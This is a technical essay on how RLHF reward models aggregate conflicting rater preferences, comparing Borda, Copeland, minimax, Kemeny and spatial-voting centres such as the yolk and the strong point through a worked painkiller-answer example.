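Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model has a unique finite fit if and only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other (Yan, 2014, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*). Sports leagues often break this condition. For example, the Detroit Lions won no games in the 2008 regular season, so the model has no finite rating for them.

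Raw votes usually meet Ford's condition because they include minority votes. In the five-rater data, no rater prefers response c to b, but two prefer c to a and two prefer b to a, which is enough to keep all the rewards finite. Majority verdicts discard those minority votes, so the condition then holds only if the Smith set contains every response. The theorem in its exact form therefore covers cycles like the painkiller example, but not cases with a Condorcet winner, where the argument for Copeland's rule is strongest.

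The penalty on squared rewards used for the Borda theorem, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$, also fixes this. Yan instead adds a small number of fictitious wins in both directions for each pair that has been compared. With 0.1 extra wins each way, a majority verdict of 1–0 becomes 1.1–0.1, or about 92% to 8%. Every pair still has the same total, so the proof applies and the ranking still follows the number of wins. Stopping training early also works in the idealised case, because small gradient steps from equal rewards always keep the response with more wins ahead.

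However, these remedies also determine the size of the reward gaps. In the five-rater case, the gap between a and b is about 1.8 when λ is 0.1, 3.4 when it is 0.01 and 5.2 when it is 0.001. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the trained model would be about 6, 30 or 190 times as likely to give a as b, even though the raters' preferences are the same each time, with 60% preferring a. Developers who choose Copeland's rule for the order it produces are therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how strongly the trained model favours the majority's choice.

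### One rater per comparison

Xiao and colleagues offer a second result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many of the standard tests. They argue that developers rarely pay two people to label the same comparison, since that would double the cost. If exactly one person labels each pair, the share of labellers who prefer a given response is always 0 or 1. Taking a majority vote then changes nothing, so ordinary RLHF already follows Copeland's rule and ranks a Condorcet winner first.

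The result is correct, but it applies to the Condorcet winner according to the labels, where each "majority" is one person. Suppose that the five raters represent a large population and that a different random member labels each pair. Response a wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Response b wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the other 24% of cases the labels form a cycle. The population's Condorcet winner, a, therefore comes first less often than b does.

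One person may also label every pair for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it gave labellers between four and nine responses to rank. Xiao and colleagues allow for labels that cycle, saying they know of no rule requiring labellers to give a strict ranking. But if a labeller does rank the responses, the resulting pairs cannot form a cycle, and the fitted reward for that prompt reproduces that person's ranking. In the painkiller example, x would come first 40% of the time, y 35% and z 25%, depending on who labelled the prompt.

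Training on many prompts weakens the result further. The theorem gives each response to each prompt its own score, but a real reward model scores them all with one network. Suppose a thousand users ask the painkiller question in slightly different words, one rater labels each comparison, and the network treats the prompts as alike. For the comparison between x and y, it receives about 650 labels one way and 350 the other. These are the original shares, so the fit follows Borda's rule again. The Condorcet guarantee therefore depends on the reward model memorising individual comparisons, but developers train reward models to generalise.

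### How developers label comparisons

The published evidence on how many people label each comparison is mixed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, reports giving most comparisons to a single labeller and drawing 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool for calibration, which supports Xiao and colleagues. But Halpern and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that many prominent deployments take a majority vote before fitting and discard the vote shares as noise. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that some studies assume majority-vote labels. The two accounts may describe different pipelines, and the OpenAI paper may not reflect current practice.

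Either way, the label for each pair is 0 or 1, but the labels differ in how well they represent the population. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors and reports that the training labellers among them agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison split the labellers by the same margin, that rate would imply majorities of about 84%, and about one label in six would contradict the majority.

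Small panels often miss the majority preference. When 60% of the population prefers a to b, a panel of three random raters picks a 65% of the time, and a panel of five 68% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. If the reward model averages over many similar prompts, these percentages replace the shares in the Borda calculation. With panels of three, the sums in the five-rater case are 1.30 for a and 1.35 for b, so the majority winner still loses. With panels of five, they are 1.37 and 1.32, so a comes first. Depending on panel size, a pipeline that takes majority votes can therefore produce anything from nearly Borda's ranking to Copeland's.

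The distinction between kinds of label also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) likens training a reward model to finding a Copeland winner, but according to the Borda theorem, the trained model ranks responses by Borda score. The paper defines the Copeland winner as the option with the largest sum of margins. In its example, every margin is 1, −1 or 0, so the sum equals wins minus losses and ranks options by Copeland score. With graded margins, the same formula gives Borda's ranking. In the painkiller example, the margins add up to +10 points for x, +20 for y and −30 for z, so y comes first. Replacing each margin with its sign makes all three sums zero.

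### Ties inside a cycle

In the painkiller example, each response has one win, so the fitted rewards satisfy $r(x) = r(y) = r(z)$. Equal rewards leave the base model's relative probabilities unchanged at every value of β. If the base model gives x 60% of the time and y and z 20% each, so does the trained model. The relative probabilities of the three responses therefore come from the base model's training text rather than from the raters' preferences. Fitting still helps rule out bad answers. If the rude refusal w were included, it would lose to all three and become much less likely.

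Equal rewards are reasonable in a symmetrical cycle. Xiao and colleagues argue that if each of the three groups makes up a third of the raters, the three responses have the same standing and should have equal probabilities. Ordinary RLHF also produces a tie in that case. The painkiller example isn't symmetrical, because one majority is 75% and another is 60%, but counting only majority wins ignores that difference.

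The tie is also easy to break. Suppose the model produces a slightly clumsier copy of z that every rater ranks just below z. Response y beats both versions, and z beats x and the copy, so y and z now have two wins each. Response x still has one, so it no longer ties for first, although no rater has changed their mind about it. In practice, noise would also produce small reward gaps, which the policy would then magnify. Swamy and colleagues object that this makes the choice between tied winners arbitrary.

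A developer who wants raters' preferences to break the tie can use the sizes of the majorities. One option is to rank the tied responses by Borda score, which puts y first. Another is minimax, which chooses the response whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are 60% for x, 65% for y and 75% for z, so minimax chooses x. Minimax is appealing because it minimises the largest share of raters who would all have preferred the same alternative.

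Minimax used alone can choose a response that loses every comparison. Suppose three responses form a cycle with majorities of 70%, and a fourth loses to each of them with 49% of the vote. Minimax chooses the fourth because its worst defeat is the smallest, while Copeland's rule ranks it last. Using minimax only to choose among responses with the highest Copeland score avoids this problem and still selects x in the painkiller example.

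Kemeny's rule uses all the margins at once, choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. If 100 raters each compare all three pairs, the order x, y, z contradicts 120 of the 300 judgments: 35 for y over x, 25 for z over y and 60 for z over x. The next best order, y, z, x, contradicts 130, and Borda's order, y, x, z, contradicts 150.

| Rule | What it compares | First in the painkiller example | First in the five-rater case |
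|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (ordinary fit to shares) | Average share of support | y | b |
| Copeland | Number of majority wins | x, y and z tie | a |
| Copeland, then Borda | Wins, then average share | y | a |
| Minimax | Size of the worst defeat | x | a |
| Kemeny | Judgments contradicted by a ranking | x | a |

All the rules except Borda's choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The rules give different results in the painkiller example because they differ in whether they put more weight on broad second-place support, which favours y, or on avoiding a large defeat.

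### Trainable losses for other rules

Computing these rules directly requires a full preference matrix, which developers almost never have. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes loss functions that work on individual comparisons, so they could replace the usual loss without a separate tally of votes.

Their Soft Kemeny loss for a comparison in which a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

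$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where τ is a smoothing parameter. When τ is small, the loss is close to 0 if the reward agrees with the rater and close to 1 if it does not. The average loss is then nearly the fraction of judgments that the reward contradicts. An and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches zero, the best-fitting rewards give a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest to one that the reward model can represent. The usual logarithmic loss behaves differently because it keeps growing as a wrong gap widens, so a few badly wrong predictions can outweigh many slightly wrong ones.

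That cap on the loss also makes training harder, because the formula's gradient vanishes when the gap is large in either direction. This is harmless when the direction is right, but if a reward model starts with a large gap in the wrong direction for some pair, training may never correct it. An and colleagues make no claim about whether training reaches the optimum.

Their Soft Copeland loss is less true to its name. For each comparison it applies an S-shaped function $s$ to the reward gap, so that gaps beyond a certain size count almost equally, and adds a penalty on large gaps. For one pair in isolation, they prove that the best gap always favours the majority. But averaged over raters, the loss for a pair is

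$$-\big(2p(a,b)-1\big)\,s\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)^2,$$

and the first factor is the majority margin. Large majorities therefore still count for more than small ones, contrary to Copeland's rule. In the painkiller example, a strong penalty keeps the gaps small, where $s$ is nearly a straight line, and the result is Borda's order, y, x, z. With a very weak penalty the gaps are large and the order becomes x, y, z, as under Kemeny's rule. Neither is the three-way tie that Copeland's rule gives. A further theorem in the paper does recover a count of wins, but they are wins according to the fitted reward, not according to the raters.

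The experiments fit this reading. An and colleagues generated artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives and gave each alternative its own score, without using a neural network. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was erratic in near-ties. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the ordinary loss did. When they mixed raters with different utility functions, Soft Kemeny always ranked a Condorcet winner first, while the ordinary loss often failed to. They did not test whether the losses would behave this way in a large reward model trained on sparse, noisy comparisons.

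*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests using a weighted sum of such losses, for example to balance Condorcet consistency against stable training. But the sum may not keep the guarantees of either loss. If the ordinary loss has enough weight, b will still come first in the five-rater case.

*Differential Voting* doesn't include a loss for minimax. With enough votes on every pair, a developer could calculate each response's worst defeat and train the reward model to predict the negative of that number, which would be −0.60 for x, −0.65 for y and −0.75 for z. Nine responses to one prompt make 36 pairs, and each pair would need many raters because an error in one vote share can change a response's worst defeat.

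## Choosing a central point: the yolk and related sets

The rules considered so far do not directly use the raters' ideal points. If developers could locate those points, they could aim for a position in the middle. The spatial theory of voting, which grew out of Duncan Black's work in political science in the 1940s, studies this idea with voters and policies in place of raters and responses. With an odd number of voters on a single dimension, the obvious choice is the median ideal point, which beats every other position. In two or more dimensions, such a position rarely exists, so the theory offers several substitutes. The best known is the yolk, a ball whose centre is as close as possible to being a median in every direction.

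### When one position beats all others

The painkiller example has three responses, but spatial theory covers every position in the plane, including those where the model has produced no response. The test for a majority winner uses median lines. A line is a median line if each side, counting the line itself, contains at least half the raters. In three or more dimensions, the equivalent is a median hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the raters in the same way.

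Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that with an odd number of raters, a position can be unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. If someone rewrites a response that lies off a median line so that it moves straight to the nearest point on the line, every rater on or beyond the line likes it better, and these raters form a majority. In the painkiller example, all three sides of the triangle formed by the ideal points are median lines. The side from A to B, for instance, has 75% of the raters on it and the rest to one side. The three sides have no point in common, so whatever response the model gives, some other position would beat it.

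Charles Plott worked out in 1967 what such a common point requires. Suppose an odd number of raters have distinct ideal points and prefer nearer responses. A position is then unbeaten if and only if it is one rater's ideal point and the other raters can be paired so that the position lies on the straight line between the two ideal points in each pair. If several raters share the central ideal point, less symmetry is needed, and the position is unbeaten if every line through it has fewer than half the ideal points on each side. An ideal point shared by more than half the raters is therefore always unbeaten.

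*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of raters. If raters prefer responses closer to their ideal points, a position can win only if every cone of directions from it contains the same share of ideal points as the opposite cone.

Real raters will almost never meet these conditions, because moving one rater slightly to the side breaks a pair. Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, note a partial exception: with an even number of voters in two dimensions, an unbeaten position can survive small changes, but its probability falls rapidly towards zero as the number of voters grows. A short list of actual responses may still include one that beats all the others on the list.

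### How far a chain of votes can lead

When every position loses to some other position, a series of majority votes can end at a response that every rater thinks is worse than the one they started with. Let v be a response at (1, 1), a direct answer with a few warnings and a little explanation.

- Groups A and C prefer x to v, so x wins by 65 to 35.
- Groups A and B prefer a plain short answer at (0, 0) to x, so the plain answer wins by 75 to 25.
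- Groups B and C prefer a long answer with many warnings, at (2.5, 3.5), to the plain one, so the long answer wins by 60 to 40.

Yet every rater prefers v to the long answer. The distances to v and to the long answer are 1.41 and 4.30 for group A, 3.16 and 3.81 for B, and 2.24 and 2.55 for C.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if raters prefer nearer responses and no position is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any position to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he drops the assumption about distance. He assumes only that each person's utility changes continuously across the space and that no two people's preferences coincide locally, and concludes that chains connect almost any two positions. Raters within group A have identical preferences, which violates the second condition, but the paper also covers voting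 rules in which exactly one side of any two-way split wins. We get such a rule if we treat each group as a single voter and any two groups together can win.

Miller warns that people often confuse Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem with McKelvey's. McKelvey's chains jump across median lines, while Schofield considered continuous paths, in which a majority must support every small movement. In two dimensions, such a path loses majority support when it reaches the relevant median line, so it stays essentially within the Pareto set, the set of positions from which no change would benefit one rater without harming another. In the example, the Pareto set is the triangle formed by the three ideal points. The long answer at (2.5, 3.5) lies outside this triangle, so a continuous path could not reach it.

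These theorems establish only which outcomes a chain of votes can reach. To steer the outcome, someone must know every rater's preferences, choose each proposal, and rely on raters to vote sincerely without looking ahead. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that even then, the person setting the agenda faces significant limits.

Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981), in *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, replace the agenda setter with random selection. At each step, a position drawn at random from those that beat the current one replaces it. They prove that under majority rule the process settles into a stable long-run distribution, which concentrates around a central region if the ideal points are close to Plott's symmetry. They conclude that the chaos is "not probabilistically significant". Their model resembles a training procedure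 that keeps sampling new responses and adopts any that most raters prefer to the current one. But the painkiller example is far from symmetrical, so a bound based on near-symmetry is much less reassuring there.

### The yolk

Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel's central region became known as the yolk. It is the smallest ball that touches every median hyperplane, or in two dimensions the smallest circle that touches every median line. If all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk is that point and its radius is zero. A larger radius means the ideal points are further from Plott's symmetry.

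In the painkiller example, any two groups form a majority, but no single group does. Every median line therefore passes through one corner of the triangle and meets the opposite side. The three sides are themselves median lines, so the yolk must touch all of them, and the smallest circle that does so is the triangle's inscribed circle. Every other median line runs between two sides from their shared corner, so it crosses this circle too. The sides have lengths 3, 4 and 5. In a right-angled triangle, the radius of the inscribed circle is half the difference between the sum of the two shorter sides and the longest side, here (3 + 4 − 5)/2 = 1. The centre is 1 unit from each side, at (1, 1).

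Response x is 1 unit from the centre, at the point where the circle touches the side from A to C. Responses y and z are both √2 (about 1.41) units away. A rule that chose the response nearest the centre would therefore choose x.

The yolk's centre is the position of v, which lost to x by 65 to 35 in the first vote of the chain, so it is not a majority winner. But the yolk does limit which positions can beat which others. Write $c$ for its centre and $\rho$ for its radius. Miller shows geometrically that a position can lose only to positions at most $2\rho$ farther from $c$ than it is. The result also has a short algebraic proof.

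Suppose a majority prefers $b$ to $a$, and let $u$ be the direction from $a$ to $b$, as a vector of length one. A rater prefers $b$ if their ideal point lies past the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ in this direction. More than half the raters do, so the median hyperplane perpendicular to $u$ also lies past the midpoint. The yolk touches that hyperplane, so its centre is at most $\rho$ short of it. The midpoint is therefore at most $\rho$ past the centre:

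$$u\cdot\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}-c\Big)\le \rho.$$

Multiplying out the squared distances from the centre gives

$$\|b-c\|^2-\|a-c\|^2 = 2\,\|b-a\|\;u\cdot\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}-c\Big)\le 2\rho\,\|b-a\|\le 2\rho\,\big(\|b-c\|+\|a-c\|\big),$$

where the last step uses the fact that going from $a$ to $b$ through the centre cannot be shorter than going directly. Dividing both sides by the sum of the two distances leaves

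$$\|b-c\|-\|a-c\|\le 2\rho.$$

A response therefore beats any other that is more than two radii farther from the centre. Each vote in one of McKelvey's chains can also move at most two radii farther out. If the radius were 0.05, getting from the centre to a position 3 units away would take at least 30 votes. In the painkiller example, though, two radii are 2 units and no response is more than 1.41 from the centre, so the bound cannot determine the winner of any of the three comparisons.

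Martin and colleagues give a separate argument for the yolk's centre, which suits cases where developers have to estimate raters' ideal points. They consider a cautious planner who knows each ideal point only to within a margin of error. The planner replaces one position with another only if a majority would support the change wherever the raters' true ideal points lie within that margin. If the margin is small, every position may be open to replacement. The smallest margin at which some position is safe from replacement is the yolk radius, and the safe position at that margin is the yolk's centre.

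In the example, if the estimated ideal points could be off by up to 1 unit, developers could not be sure that a majority prefers x to v, because a member of group A whose true ideal point was (1, 0) would prefer v. But the yolk radius depends on how the ideal points are arranged, not on developers' actual margin of error. With a margin of 0.3 units, they could be sure that a majority prefers x to v. If the margin were 2 units, there would be many positions that no alternative was certain to beat, so this argument would not single out the centre.

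### The uncovered set

The uncovered set leaves out only positions that have a clearly better replacement, so it may not yield a single winner. Position A covers position B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. The uncovered set contains every position that no other position covers. Nicholas Miller proposed the idea in 1980 for a finite list of alternatives, and McKelvey extended it to continuous space.

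An uncovered position beats any other position either directly or in two steps, by beating a third position that beats the other. It therefore beats the yolk's centre in at most two steps. Each step moves at most two yolk radii farther out, so the whole uncovered set lies within four radii ($4\rho$) of the centre. Miller examined many arrangements of ideal points by computer and found that the set's boundary usually lay about 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre.

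None of x, y and z covers another, because each beats exactly one of the others. Once v is added, it covers y, because it beats y by 65 to 35 and also beats z, the only response that y beats, by 75 to 25. The uncovered set of the four is then x, z and v, whereas the Smith set contains all four. In the whole plane, the four-radius bound excludes no further positions in this example, because a circle of radius 4 around (1, 1) contains the entire triangle, and positions outside the triangle are covered anyway.

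McKelvey (1983), in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change*, argues for the uncovered set because different political institutions lead to outcomes within it. It contains the equilibrium outcomes of two-candidate competition in a large electorate, cooperation in small committees, and strategic voting in a legislature whose members control the agenda. Reward modelling has no candidates or legislators, so this argument does not carry over directly, but the definition is still a reasonable filter. If response A beats response B and everything B beats, it is hard to see why a model meant to follow majorities should prefer B. The filter does not determine how to rank the uncovered responses.

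### The spatial Copeland winner

The spatial version of Copeland's rule compares a response with every position in the plane, and the winner is the position that loses to the smallest area of other positions. Political scientists also call this winning position the strong point.

Guillermo Owen and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1989 that, in two dimensions, the strong point is a weighted average of the ideal points. Each voter's weight is the fraction of directions in which that voter is the median. In the example, a group is the median for the directions whose median lines pass through its corner of the triangle, so its weight is the angle at that corner divided by 180°. The angles are 90° for A, 36.9° for B and 53.1° for C, giving weights of 0.500, 0.205 and 0.295. The strong point is therefore at

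$$0.500\,(0,0)+0.205\,(4,0)+0.295\,(0,3)\approx(0.82,\;0.89),$$

about 0.21 from the centre of the yolk.

The area of positions that beat a response $a$ has a simple form. In any direction $u(\theta)$, those positions extend from $a$ to its mirror image in the median line perpendicular to that direction. If $h(\theta)$ is how far along $u(\theta)$ the median line lies, then

$$\text{area}(a)=2\int_0^{\pi}\big(h(\theta)-a\cdot u(\theta)\big)^2\,d\theta=\text{area}(s)+\pi\,\|a-s\|^2,$$

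where $s$ is the strong point. Ranking responses by this area is therefore the same as ranking them by distance from the strong point.

| Position | Distance from yolk centre | Distance from strong point | Area of positions that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| y | 1.41 | 1.48 | 8.9 |
| z | 1.41 | 1.51 | 9.3 |
| v (yolk centre) | 0 | 0.21 | 2.2 |
| Strong point | 0.21 | 0 | 2.1 |

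Both centres put x first, and the strong point also puts y slightly ahead of z. The strong point has a more direct justification than the yolk because it minimises the area of alternatives that a majority would prefer to it. However, this area gives equal weight to all positions, including those of responses that nobody would write. It also treats a loss to a 51% majority the same as a loss to a 75% majority.

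### The case for a central reward

Either centre could supply a reward that falls with distance:

$$r(a)=-\|a-c\|.$$

The best argument for such a reward is that responses can't act as spoilers. The centre depends only on the raters' ideal points, so adding, removing or duplicating a response leaves the order of the others unchanged, which neither Borda's rule nor Copeland's can guarantee. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the reward uses distances as well as rankings and works only for raters whose preferences fit the ideal-point model. In practice, the guarantee also requires the estimated ideal points to be the same whichever responses the raters see.

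Unanimity also holds in the example. If every rater prefers one response to another, every ideal point is nearer to the preferred response, and so is every point inside the triangle, including the centre.

A central reward does not satisfy Condorcet consistency. Suppose the model has produced x, y and v but not z. Response x beats each of the others by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it has the highest Borda score. The yolk reward still ranks v first, because v is at the centre. A developer could defend v as less vulnerable to responses that the model might produce later, since the area of positions that beat v is about half the area that beats x. This defence is weak if the three responses are the only realistic options.

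Training makes this problem hard to avoid, because a language model can generate new responses. Starting from equal probabilities for x, y and z, a policy trained on the yolk reward with β = 10 would give x about 97% of the time. If v were also available, the policy would almost always give v, even though 65% of raters prefer x to v.

Raters can also gain by exaggerating. If group A convinced the developers that its ideal point was (−3, 0), meaning even less caution than it wants, the yolk's centre would move to about (0.12, 1.29). That is 1.30 from A's true ideal point, compared with 1.41 if A answered honestly.

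### Group sizes and the number of raters

Neither the yolk nor the strong point would move if the group sizes changed from 40%, 35% and 25% to 49%, 49% and 2%. Any two groups would still form a majority, so the median lines would be the same. Copeland's rule is also unaffected by this change, but such insensitivity is more troubling in a method meant to find a central position, because a group of 2% pulls the centre as strongly as a group of 25% would. The mean ideal point would change with the group sizes.

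A small change in the groups' shares can also make the centre jump. With shares of 49%, 30% and 21%, the yolk is still the inscribed circle. With 51%, 29% and 20%, group A has a majority, so every median line passes through its ideal point and the yolk shrinks to that point, (0, 0). Raising group A's share by two percentage points therefore moves the centre by 1.41 units.

Recruiting more raters shrinks the yolk towards a point only for some populations. *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk* (Tovey, 1990) considers raters drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It calls the distribution strictly centred if every half-plane that excludes some fixed point contains less than half the population. The radius of the sample's yolk then shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and its centre converges to that point. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a disc or square meet the condition.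 For 600 raters drawn uniformly from a square with sides of length 1, Tovey's bound puts the chance of a radius above 0.2 at less than 1 in 10,000. In Miller's simulations, the expected radius fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters.

Tovey proves that the radius does not shrink to zero for some distributions that are not strictly centred, such as one in which three points that are not on one line each hold a positive share of the population. The painkiller example is such a case, and its radius would still be 1 with a million raters from the same three groups.

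Larger samples may not settle where the centre is. Tovey considers four equal groups at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The yolk of this population is the square's inscribed circle, with radius 0.5. In a large random sample, small differences in group size almost always remove some of the sides from the set of median lines. The sample's yolk is then usually the inscribed circle of a right-angled triangle formed by two sides and a diagonal, with radius 0.29. The triangle depends on chance, so developers who recruited a new panel could get a quite different centre.

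Polarised groups cause a similar problem. Miller places 435 ideal points in two clusters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, much like the contemporary US House of Representatives. The yolk lies right against the inner edge of the larger cluster, and moving a single point from left to right moves it to the other side. The yolk is therefore a good guide to the middle when opinions are spread evenly around a centre, but much less reliable when raters fall into a few distinct groups, as in the example.

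### Computing the yolk

For an odd number of raters, finding the yolk means choosing a centre and a radius to solve

$$\min_{c,\,\rho}\;\rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad |u\cdot c-h(u)|\le\rho\;\text{ for every direction }u,$$

where $h(u)$ gives the position of the median hyperplane perpendicular to $u$. This would be an ordinary linear program, a type of problem that computers solve easily, if there were not infinitely many directions. McKelvey's shortcut was to use only limiting median hyperplanes, which pass through at least as many ideal points as there are dimensions. In two dimensions these are the median lines through at least two ideal points. The resulting ball is the LP yolk, after "linear programming".

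McKelvey believed that the shortcut was exact, but Richard Stone and Craig Tovey showed in 1992 that it is not. Hu and Bailey (2024) show that with an odd number of voters in two dimensions, the true radius is at most twice the LP radius, but the two centres can be arbitrarily far apart relative to the true radius. They also show that with an even number of voters, or in three or more dimensions, the LP radius can be arbitrarily small compared with the true one.

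One of their examples has six voters, at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and the four points (±2, ±ε), where ε is small. The vertical lines through (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both median lines, so the yolk's radius must be at least 1. But each of those lines passes through only one ideal point, so the shortcut leaves them out. When ε is 0.1, the LP radius is about 0.1, a tenth of the true value. A developer who relied on it would wrongly believe that the voters were close to having a majority winner.

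The shortcut gives the right answer in the painkiller example, where the sides of the triangle determine the yolk. It also works well for large samples from some populations. McKelvey and Tovey (1991) prove in *Approximation of the Yolk by the LP Yolk* that the two balls converge if the population has a continuous distribution over a convex region of the plane. This condition excludes populations that consist of a few tight groups with gaps between them.

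Exact methods make the shortcut unnecessary in two dimensions. Tovey published the first polynomial-time algorithm in 1992, and its running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of voters. Later work reduced the exponent to slightly more than 4/3. Gudmundsson and Wong (2019), in *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines*, approximate the yolk to any chosen accuracy in close to linear time. Any of these methods would be practical for a typical labelling team of a few dozen or a few hundred raters.

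The number of behaviour dimensions is a bigger obstacle. John Bartholdi and colleagues proved that if it can grow without limit, even checking whether the yolk's radius is zero is co-NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works for every case. Developers could instead sample many directions and solve the linear program for those alone. Leaving out constraints can make the ball too small but never too large, so this would give a lower bound on the radius but no guarantee about the centre. In three or more dimensions there may also be several yolks of the same size, in which case developers would need another rule to choose between their centres.

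### What training would require

There appears to be no published reward model that scores responses by their distance from a yolk's centre. Developers who wanted to build one would first need to estimate each rater's ideal point, which means recording who made each comparison. If $v_i$ is rater $i$'s ideal point, the difference between its squared distances to two responses is

$$\|v_i-b\|^2-\|v_i-a\|^2=2\,v_i\cdot(a-b)+\|b\|^2-\|a\|^2.$$

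The expression is linear in $v_i$, so developers can estimate the ideal point by ordinary logistic regression if they know the responses' positions and the chance of choosing $a$ is a logistic function of this difference. Each comparison indicates only which side of a line the ideal point is probably on, so a rater must judge several pairs that differ in different directions. *PAL* already learns ideal points for reward modelling, and political scientists have long estimated them for legislators. *Uncovered set and applications* (2017) describes a technique for locating the uncovered set from such estimates. Legislators vote on the same bills, but RLHF raters often see different responses, so developers would also need a model that estimates each response's position on every behaviour dimension. Ideal points may also change with the prompt, since someone who wants a short answer about painkillers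 may want a long one about tax law.

Developers would also need a metric, which determines how much detail counts as much as one unit of caution. Rescaling one dimension keeps the median lines in corresponding places but turns circles into ellipses, so the smallest circle changes. If the developers stretched the detail scale in the painkiller example so that one unit counted as two, x and y would be equally far from the new centre. With any greater stretch, y would come first.

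The raters' choices limit the size of such an error. With the positions otherwise fixed, the three groups' rankings are consistent only with a stretch factor between about 0.76 and 1.10. Below that range, group A would prefer z to y, and above it group B would prefer x to z. Response x stays nearest the centre throughout the range, so in this case a modest error in the metric would not change the winner. But it could change the order of y and z, which tie at the original scale. Response z moves ahead if detail counts for slightly less, and y moves ahead if it counts for slightly more.

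## Deciding each behaviour dimension separately

Developers can ask raters about one dimension at a time. Raters decide how cautious the response should be, then how detailed, and the developers aim for a response that combines the two answers. Each question has a stable majority answer, so no cycle appears. This approach also lets developers postpone choosing a metric, whereas a reward based on the yolk requires one from the start.

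### A median on each dimension

The method relies on a result Duncan Black published in 1948. Preferences on one dimension are single-peaked if each rater has a favourite level and, on either side of it, prefers levels closer to it. No majority then prefers any other level to the median rater's favourite. If someone proposes more caution than the median rater wants, that rater and everyone who wants less will oppose it, and they make up at least half of the raters. The same argument applies to proposals for less caution. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, adds that raters then have no reason to misreport their preferences. He warns that strategic misreporting returns when alternatives differ in several dimensions.

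Gerald Kramer extended Black's idea in 1972. He defined a combination of levels as stable if no majority wants to change one dimension while the others stay fixed. In the ideal-point model with ordinary distances, a rater's favourite level of caution doesn't depend on how detailed the response is. Such preferences are called separable, and the stable combination is the coordinate-wise median, which pairs the median level of caution with the median level of detail. If raters wanted more warnings in longer explanations, the choices of caution and detail would depend on each other, and in a stable combination each level would have to be the majority choice given the other.

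In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle used a similar idea to explain why legislatures reach stable decisions. Committees divide the work by jurisdiction, and rules limit who can amend a proposal. He called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, which is stable under those rules even if a majority would prefer another combination of policies. Developers create a similar structure when they collect separate judgments on caution and detail.

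In the painkiller example, 65% of raters want no warnings and 75% want no extra explanation. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (0, 0), which is group A's ideal point. Response x is nearest to it, then y, then z.

There is a good case for choosing the coordinate-wise median. An unbeaten position must lie on every median line, so if one exists, it is this median. The method also needs less information than the yolk, because stretching the detail scale doesn't change which level of detail is the median. Developers need a distance metric only at the end, to find the nearest available response.

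However, (1, 1) beats (0, 0) by 60 to 40. Group B accepts some unwanted explanation in return for warnings, and group C accepts some unwanted warnings in return for explanation. Separate votes cannot produce this trade, because most raters oppose more warnings and most oppose more explanation.

### Who defines the dimensions

Another designer might describe these responses by how much they add to the plain answer and whether the addition is mainly warnings or explanation, rather than by caution and detail. The first dimension is the sum of caution and detail, and the second is the difference between them, so the change amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

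Groups A, B and C want caution and detail to sum to 0, 4 and 3, so the median sum is 3. They want differences, caution minus detail, of 0, 4 and −3, so the median difference is 0. A sum of 3 and a difference of 0 give the position (1.5, 1.5), and the nearest response is now z. Turning the axes by 30 degrees instead makes y the nearest.

| Axes turned by | Coordinate-wise median | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z |
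|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| 30° | (1.30, 0.75) | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.72 |
| 45° | (1.50, 1.50) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.14 |

As the axes turn from 0 to 90 degrees, x is nearest up to about 18 degrees, y up to 40, z up to 65, and then x again. The ideal points and the distances between them do not change, so which of the three members of the cycle is chosen depends on how the designer describes the responses.

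Feld and Grofman studied this problem for legislatures that decide one issue at a time. They examined the set of all medians that different choices of issue dimensions could produce. They named it the Schattschneider set, after a political scientist who considered the power to define the alternatives especially important.

William Riker raised a related objection in 1980, which *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* describes as the most important criticism of structure-induced equilibrium. Institutions are not fixed from outside, so people who lose under one set of rules can try to change the rules. In the example, group A has reason to keep caution and detail as the dimensions, while group C would do better with their sum and difference.

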